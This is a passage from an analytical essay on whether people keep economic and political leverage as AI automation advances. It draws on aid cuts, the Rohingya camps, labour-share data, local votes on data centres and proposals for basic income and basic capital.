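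People often mistake such projections for counts. Devex's *Aid cuts could lead to millions of deaths by decade's end* reports a finding by Brooke Nichols of Boston University that more than 787,000 people "have already died". That number comes from an online tracker that estimates deaths from the size of the cuts rather than counting them.

### What people have observed so far

The interruption of services is well documented. The Center for Global Development reports that cancelled awards had supported about 2.3 million people on HIV treatment, and that cuts in Yemen ended food aid for 2.4 million people. The charity Mercy Corps ended 42 programmes that could have reached more than 3.6 million people, according to its report *The Human Toll of U.S. Foreign Aid Cuts Six Months On*. Officials promised to exempt life-saving work, but the Center found that the exemptions gave limited relief because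 few staff remained to process them.

Deaths are much harder to establish. Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Elon Musk, who led the effort to close USAID, both said no deaths had been linked to the cuts. *Trump's team says 'no children' died from USAID cuts* (Daniel, Augustine and colleagues, 2026) describes three children whose parents believe the loss of medical services contributed to their deaths. These cases make the officials' claim hard to believe, but they can't show how many people died.

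The national figures available by late 2026 are mixed:

- **HIV.** International HIV aid fell by 18% in 2025. Even so, UNAIDS's *Ending AIDS starts with access* (2026) reports that 32.1 million people are receiving treatment, that treatment is still expanding slowly, and that fewer people are dying of AIDS-related illnesses.
- **Malaria.** Reported deaths in Burkina Faso fell from about 3,500 in 2024 to just under 2,000 in 2025, according to allAfrica's *Burkina Faso Records Dramatic Drop in Malaria Burden* (2026). Malawi's reported cases fell by a quarter between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, which allAfrica's *Malawi Records Sharp Drop in Malaria Cases* (2026) attributes partly to mosquito nets handed out in 2024 and 2025. But cases rose across southern Africa as a whole over two years, and malaria deaths jumped in northern Cameroon, where medicines ran short.
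- **War.** Center for Global Development's *US Aid Cuts Fueled Conflict in Africa* compares regions that relied heavily on American aid with others that did not. Armed conflict had followed similar trends in both, but after January 2025 it rose by about 5% in the regions that relied on aid. That implies roughly 1,000 additional deaths in 2025.

These figures are evidence against an immediate, general surge in deaths, but they don't show that the cuts were harmless. Deaths from malaria might have fallen further with full funding, and people who stop HIV treatment can take years to die. A million additional deaths would also be hard to detect, because they would raise the world's annual total by less than 2% and many of the poorest countries don't register most deaths. The cuts have made counting harder still. Refugees International (2026) reports a sharp decline in data collection because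 many of the programmes that gathered the data have closed. Hundreds of thousands of deaths from the cuts are plausible, but no count has yet confirmed them or ruled them out.

### Who replaced the money

Most other donors cut their aid at the same time. Total aid fell by 23.1% in real terms in 2025, the largest annual drop on record, to 0.26% of donors' income. IISD's *ODA in historic decline* reports that the United States accounted for three-quarters of the fall, and Germany, Britain, Japan and France for most of the rest. Aid had grown by almost a third between 2019 and 2023, but that growth did not ensure that it would last. Private charity was too small to fill the gap. The Gates Foundation, one of the largest private donors to global health, spends about $9 billion a year on all its work, while government aid fell by about $41 billion.

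Some of the patients' own governments committed more money. South Africa promised more funding to keep people on HIV treatment. Nigeria's parliament added $200 million to the health budget, though American health aid there may have fallen by about $500 million. Nigeria's health minister said that responsibility for citizens' health care "ultimately rests on us". These governments have ties to the patients that foreign donors lack, because the patients and their families are citizens who pay taxes and can vote or protest.

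The United States also restored some of the aid it had cut. By late 2025, according to the Center for Global Development, evidence suggested that American health funding was back near its previous level, but the United States had made no significant new humanitarian awards since January. People caught in a new emergency therefore had less protection than patients in an established programme.

### Rations in the Rohingya camps

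About 1.2 million Rohingya, members of a mainly Muslim minority from Myanmar, live as refugees in Bangladesh. Most fled a violent campaign by Myanmar's army in 2017. Bangladesh bars them from most legal work, so they cannot support themselves or pressure donors by withholding their labour.

In 2023 the UN's World Food Programme ran short of money and cut the monthly food ration from $12 to $8 a person. By the end of the year, 15.1% of young children in the camps were acutely malnourished, the highest proportion since 2017 and just above the World Health Organization's emergency threshold of 15%. The programme raised the ration again in 2024. In February 2025, 27% more children needed treatment for severe malnutrition than a year earlier. The American cuts were too recent to explain much of the increase, and new arrivals and disease probably contributed.

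Donors met 46% of the UN's $934.5 million appeal for the Rohingya in 2025 (Oxfam, *Rohingya crisis enters tenth year*, 2026). The UN then asked for about a quarter less in 2026. *Rohingya Camps* (Zonaid, 2026) reports that new ration cuts are spreading hunger. Save the Children expects 35% of the refugees to face "crisis" or "emergency" levels of hunger this year (WebWire, *Bangladesh*), and the Center for Global Development cites reports of rising deaths from malnutrition in the camps. In July Bangladesh's government gave 400 tonnes of rice (BSS, *Govt hands over rice to WFP for Rohingya food assistance*, 2026), or about a third of a kilogram for each refugee.

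A $12 ration for everyone in the camps would cost about $173 million a year, or less than $3 out of every million dollars of the donor countries' income. The donors could easily afford this but, as in Equatorial Guinea, having enough money has not ensured that it arrives. Still, the population has not collapsed during nine years of unreliable aid. Most of the refugees have survived, and about 30,000 children are born in the camps each year.

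### Severely disabled people

Some people with severe disabilities will never be able to do paid work, and their care can cost more than $100,000 a year. Rich countries still provide for many of them. On average, OECD countries spend roughly 2% of national income on sickness and disability support, about eight times the share that donors give in foreign aid. Much of this support, however, goes to people who have worked or could work again.

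Relatives helped win much of this support. In the 1960s Willowbrook, a state institution in New York, held more than 5,000 people with intellectual disabilities, many of them naked, filthy and unattended. Conditions began to improve after a television report in 1972 and a lawsuit by residents' parents. Parents in Pennsylvania meanwhile went to court to win schooling for disabled children, and in 1975 Congress made it a right nationwide. The children had no leverage, but their parents could vote, sue and talk to journalists. Other voters had reasons to support them, since anyone can have a disabled child or become disabled.

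Whether people get aid also depends on the exact wording of the law. Medicaid must pay for nursing-home care for everyone who qualifies, but states can limit the number of people who get many kinds of care at home. More than 600,000 Americans are on waiting lists for such care.

This protection failed badly in French psychiatric hospitals during the Second World War. The historian Isabelle von Bueltzingsloewen estimates that about 45,000 patients died of hunger and its effects. In her account, the French government had no plan to kill them. Like other people, patients received official rations that were too small to live on. Most people got extra food from the black market, a garden or relatives in the countryside, but patients shut away from their families could not. Deaths fell after the government granted the hospitals extra food in December 1942.

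A disabled child today benefits from parents who have wages and votes. Under full automation, people without work would still have relatives, but most of those relatives would be out of work too. If a few owners or AI systems controlled all the resources, only people with ties to those owners would have advocates like those parents, unless elections and courts still had power over the owners.

### When survival is cheap for the giver

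Even weak goodwill could keep people alive if the world were rich enough to do it with a small share of its output. Suppose a person needs $1,000 worth of goods a year, close to the World Bank's poverty line. Fully supporting all 8.2 billion people would then take about 7% of the world's present output, a far larger share than any donor country gives to strangers.

The table applies this to the earlier worked example, in which output and land rent both rise 63-fold while the number of people stays the same.

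| Situation | Cost of supporting one person | Share of output needed to support everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Today | $1,000 | 7% |
| Output up 63-fold, prices unchanged | $1,000 | 0.11% |
| Land stays a fifth of the cost, because producers use less of it as rent rises | $2,300 | 0.25% |
| Land starts as a fifth of the cost, and producers cannot use less of it | $13,400 | 1.5% |
| Land is the whole cost | $63,000 | 7% |

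If prices stayed the same, the owners of about a ninth of the economy could support everyone by giving 1% of their income, roughly what Norway gives now. If rents rose but producers used less land, so that land stayed at a fifth of the cost, it would take the owners of about a quarter of the economy giving 1%. That would be about 0.25% of output, close to the share of income that donor countries gave in 2025, after the cuts. In either case, people could survive even if most owners gave nothing. But if producers kept needing as much land as before, supporting everyone would take about 1.5% of output, so even 1% from every owner would not be enough. People who depended entirely on gifts would also need some protection against sudden cuts, because they could not wait a year for donors to change their minds.

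If land were the whole cost of survival, however, growth would not make it cheaper relative to income. An owner would have to give up the same 7% as today, because each plot that fed people could earn 63 times as much from other users. Energy would have the same effect if its supply could not keep up with demand. People's chances of surviving on goodwill therefore depend more on how much scarce land and energy it takes to keep a person alive than on how rich the economy becomes.

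## How much leverage people have now, and how it could be made to last

Most people do not yet depend on anyone's goodwill, because employers, tax offices, armies and politicians still need them. If that need were disappearing, ordinary statistics should begin to show it. Many of the latest figures come from the United States, where most of the leading AI firms are based.

### Work and pay

American workers received 52.8% of output in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. That is the lowest share since the series began in 1947. It was 63.9% in early 2000, according to Crosby's *A new low for American workers* (2026). Another measure, which excludes self-employed people's earnings, fell to 49.6% of national income in the third quarter. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US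 income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers get less than half.

Most of the decline in workers' share of income since 2000 came before firms used AI widely, so AI cannot be the main cause. The decline also did not make workers poorer on average. Their share fell by about a sixth, so pay per hour would still have risen if output per hour grew by more than 21%, and it grew by more than half. A falling share is a sign of relative disempowerment, while a sign of absolute disempowerment would be real pay falling for years across most occupations, which has not happened.

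Employment has changed less than the labour share. Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026) quotes Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, who said in November that there had been "relatively little displacement" so far, but he saw signs that AI was replacing younger, less experienced workers in some sectors. In a 2025 study of payroll records, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of people in their early twenties had fallen by 16% in the most exposed occupations, relative to less exposed ones. Irwin and colleagues cite this as a 16% rise in unemployment, but someone who can't get a first job in programming may find other work and so not be unemployed. Leverage would be disappearing if such people could find no other work, but there is little sign of that yet.

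### Taxes, soldiers and officials

Governments still get most of their revenue by taxing people's work and spending. In the 2025 financial year, about half of American federal revenue came from personal income tax (some of it on dividends and capital gains) and a third from payroll taxes. Less than a tenth came from taxes on company profits. In the average OECD country, income tax and social contributions raise about half of all revenue, and taxes on consumption about three-tenths. If a government were ceasing to need its citizens, a growing share of its revenue would come from AI firms or from machines it owned, and this has not happened.

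Tax revenue might shrink before anything replaced it. If labour's share of national income fell to 10%, a tax of half of all wages would raise 5% of national income, less than American payroll taxes raise now. Consumption taxes would last longer, because people without jobs still buy things. But if those people lived on state payments, the government would only be taking back some of the money it had given them.

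The leverage of soldiers and police depends less on their numbers than on whether the force could act if they refused orders. By 2025 drones caused most of the casualties in the war in Ukraine, yet both armies still struggled to find enough soldiers, and Ukraine had lowered its minimum conscription age from 27 to 25 in 2024. Civil services still need people too. About 300,000 employees left the American federal government in 2025, but mainly because the administration wanted to shrink it, not because machines could do their work.

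### Votes on data centres

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten American states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centres, by CNBC's count. They sided against data centres in nearly every one, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026) reports that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, and that opponents cited utility bills, water use and air pollution.

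These voters obstructed some of the richest companies in the world, and they did not need jobs that anyone valued to do it. They also objected to competition for electricity and water, a mild form of what Kulveit and colleagues fear, long before that competition threatened anyone's survival.

The votes are weaker evidence about the country as a whole, because such measures reach the ballot mostly where opposition is already strong. A developer that loses in one town can build in another, and state legislatures can often overrule towns. Legislatures or courts routinely setting such votes aside would be a sign that voters were losing leverage, but it is too early to know whether they will.

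Most people in the world have less electoral leverage than this. The V-Dem Institute, which measures democracy, estimated that 72% of the world's population lived under autocracies in 2024, the highest share since 1978. AI did not cause this, but it could make the loss of leverage harder to reverse.

### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička objects that in gradual scenarios each loss of power leads to the next, and nobody pushes back hard enough to reverse the process. Workers have resisted new technology before. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811–12, farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 and won limits on the use of AI. Many of the people whose jobs AI now threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than earlier workers were.

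People might also react before AI takes their jobs. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which the expectation of very powerful AI changes society enough to redirect how people develop and use it. If enough people believed a forecast of disempowerment, they could then act to prevent it.

But resistance does not always work. Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death in 1812, and the government sent about 12,000 soldiers against the textile workers. Jedlička concedes that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order for decades or even permanently. He also accepts that a gradual scenario might unfold for a long time before unrest suddenly interrupted it.

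Kulveit and colleagues had partly anticipated the objection in 2025. In a passage that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, they argue that pressure on one part of society weakens resistance in the others. For example, firms that profit from replacing workers can defeat a law to protect human jobs by spending some of the money on lobbying and on changing public opinion. Mowshowitz adds that stopping people from using AI would take far more coordination than stopping its development, because every firm and country that held back would lose ground to those that did not.

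The data-centre votes support Jedlička's view of the present, since companies with enormous resources lost almost everywhere. Kulveit and colleagues' reply mainly concerns a later stage, when those companies would be richer and voters would have less to withhold. The outcome then depends on whether people feel the harm while workers, soldiers and officials can still refuse to cooperate. The long comfortable phase that Duvenaud expects is therefore more dangerous than it sounds, because people might have no reason to revolt until they could no longer succeed.

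If hungry people revolted and automated forces suppressed them, many of the deaths would result from violence rather than neglect. Jedlička's objection is therefore a reason to think a peaceful slide into mass starvation is less likely, but not a reason to think people would be safer. Resistance is least likely to interrupt a slow fall in births, because no single event would prompt people to protest.

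### Turning leverage into claims on income

While people still have leverage, they could use it to gain a right to income that does not depend on work. One option is a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone without conditions. Another is universal basic capital, which gives everyone a right to part of the income from capital, for example through a public fund that owns shares in AI firms. Governments could pay for a basic income by taxing capital, compute, land, consumption or tokens, the small units of text that AI systems process.

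Growiec and colleagues compared how these policies would affect inequality as automation advances. In their model, production needs both hardware, such as robots and chips, and thinking, which people or AI software can supply. Once AI can do all the thinking, software is no longer scarce, because firms can copy it onto any suitable machine. Hardware takes longer to build, so it limits growth, and hardware owners' share of income rises towards 100%. To keep working, a policy therefore has to apply to the hardware or the income from it.

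| Policy | What it spreads | Under full automation |
|---|---|---|
| Universal basic capital | Ownership and income | Still works, and grows with the capital stock |
| Tax on capital or compute, paid out as basic income | Income only | Still works if owners cannot evade it |
| State permits to build robots or compute, with the revenue paid out | Income only | Still works, and is harder to evade |
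| Tax on land or energy, paid out | Income only | Probably works, but less certain |
| Tax on consumption, paid out | Income only | Weaker, and may fail if machines use much of the output themselves |
| Tax on tokens, paid out | Income only, and mainly early on | Fades as software's share of income shrinks |

The result for token taxes assumes that software earns little once it is plentiful. If one firm controlled the best AI system, it could keep charging a high price, and a token tax could keep raising money. The model also leaves out land. If Barnett is right that land will remain the scarce resource, a land tax could matter more than the table suggests, and nobody can move land abroad to avoid it. The model measures inequality, so it cannot show whether an equal share would buy enough food.

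Growiec and colleagues add that people must not be able to sell their basic capital, or ownership would become concentrated again. A capital tax doesn't change who owns and controls capital, so owners still have a reason to hide income, move it abroad or lobby for a basic income that grows more slowly than their profits.

A basic income also has to rise with prices and output. In 2010 Iran began paying almost everyone a fixed sum each month, worth about $45 per person at first. The government left the amount unchanged for years, and by 2021 inflation had removed more than four-fifths of its value.

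### How much could AI profits pay for?

Nayebi (2025), in *An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income*, calculated how productive AI would have to be to fund $12,000 a year for every American adult, which would cost about 11% of GDP. Nayebi assumes that the government receives 14.5% of capital income, roughly the effective rate of federal company tax, and that running AI uses up half or more of it. Under these assumptions, AI would have to be five to six times as productive as earlier automation. It would reach that level around 2028 if its productivity doubled every year, or around 2052 if it doubled every ten years.

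But this threshold cannot be right. Even if capital received all national income, 14.5% of that income would be 14.5% of GDP, or about 7% after running costs. To yield 11% of GDP, capital would have to earn about one and a half times GDP. The formula allows this because it doesn't cap capital's share at 100%.

The calculation works with a higher tax. If the government received a third of capital income and running costs again took half, capital would need to earn about 66% of national income. Nayebi finds that AI about three times as productive as earlier automation would be enough. Better AI would not pay for this basic income at today's tax rate, which is close to the opposite of the headline result. The model also reserves 58% of tasks for people and leaves out what governments already spend company taxes on, so it does not describe a government whose other revenue has disappeared.

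In Nayebi's model, a monopoly makes a basic income easier to fund because monopolists earn larger profits that the state can tax. But Jackson and Kanik (2026) find in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* that when AI first begins to replace workers, a monopolist's profits grow more slowly than those workers' losses, so a profit tax alone cannot compensate them. The government would also have to tax people whose wages AI had raised, such as AI engineers. Later, the profits become large enough to cover the losses. A government that relied on a monopolist for most of its revenue would also have a strong reason to please it.

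### What governments have done so far

No large country has adopted a permanent universal basic income, and Growiec and colleagues write that no country has. But the Marshall Islands comes close: since November 2025 it has paid each resident citizen about $200 every three months from a trust fund that the United States helped finance.

The United States has enacted a small version of basic capital. Under a 2025 law, the government puts $1,000 into an investment account for children born between 2025 and 2028 whose parents open one, and the money is invested in funds of American shares. The owners can withdraw the money as adults, so the accounts lack the restriction that Growiec and colleagues consider essential. In August 2025 the government also took a stake of nearly 10% in the chipmaker Intel, but it did not give citizens a claim on the returns.

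Taxes aimed at automation have mostly remained proposals. South Korea reduced a tax break for automation equipment after 2017, and Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a "robot tax" in the United States in October 2025. By then, more than 30 American states had instead exempted data centres from sales tax. Jackson and Kanik quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who expects "taxes on people like me" and perhaps on AI companies. They also quote OpenAI's call for governments to rely more on capital gains and company taxes, though neither company will pay more as a result of these statements until a legislature acts on them.

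### Countries that own little AI capital

Most countries have no leading AI firm to tax or nationalise. This is partly why Irwin and colleagues propose a token tax, which governments would collect where people use AI rather than where the firm is based. If a customer in Kenya paid an American firm $1 for AI services, a 10% tax would give Kenya's government 10 cents.

The tax could help such countries for a while, but it would raise little from poor customers. If people spent 1% of their income on AI services, a 10% tax would raise 0.1% of national income. If they lost their wages, they would buy less, and the revenue would fall when they needed it most. Irwin and colleagues would also exempt services sold between businesses. In Growiec and colleagues' model, a token tax holds up worst of the policies under full automation.

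Poor countries could instead buy shares abroad while their people still have wages. A government that saved 1% of a national income of $2,000 per person for ten years would have $200 per person. If that fund kept pace with the 63-fold growth in the earlier example, it would be worth $12,600 per person, and a 5% payout would provide $630 a year. If prices stayed the same, this would cover nearly two-thirds of the $1,000 it costs to support a person.

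Shares in foreign companies are safe only as long as foreign governments respect the owners' rights. Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's reserves in 2022 in response to its invasion of Ukraine. If a richer country stopped payments on a poor country's shares with less justification, the poor country would have little power to recover its money. Land, minerals and electricity at home are harder for outsiders to withhold, but not every country has enough of them to bargain with. The remaining option is for rich countries to fund a basic income for everyone, but their recent record on foreign aid gives little reason to count on it.

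### Can a promise outlast the need for people?

A later legislature can repeal any ordinary law. In 1960 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Flemming v. Nestor* that workers have no property right to future Social Security pensions, even after years of paying the tax that funds them. Constitutions are harder to change, but they still depend on officials obeying judges.

Property that people already hold has lasted somewhat better than government payments. From 2005 the British government paid money into a Child Trust Fund for each newborn child. A new government ended the payments within six years, but about six million children kept their accounts. A government can end a basic income by not paying it, and Alaska's politicians have withheld part of the state's dividend. Taking shares from millions of people would be more visible and would alarm other owners.

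Universal basic capital might not get this protection in full. If people cannot sell their shares, a public fund will probably hold them, and a later government could change the fund's rules. Several independent funds would be harder to capture than one. Families could also own some things directly, such as a home, land or solar panels, although the poorest would need help to buy them.

Irwin and colleagues want governments to pass AI taxes before they lose the incentive to. Early laws would help, because people can still strike and vote for them, but someone would have to enforce those laws later against the richest firms or the government itself. Requiring human judges, police and soldiers, even where machines were cheaper, would preserve some people's power to refuse to cooperate. But those people might not use that power on everyone else's behalf, and a government that feared falling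 behind a rival could drop the requirement.
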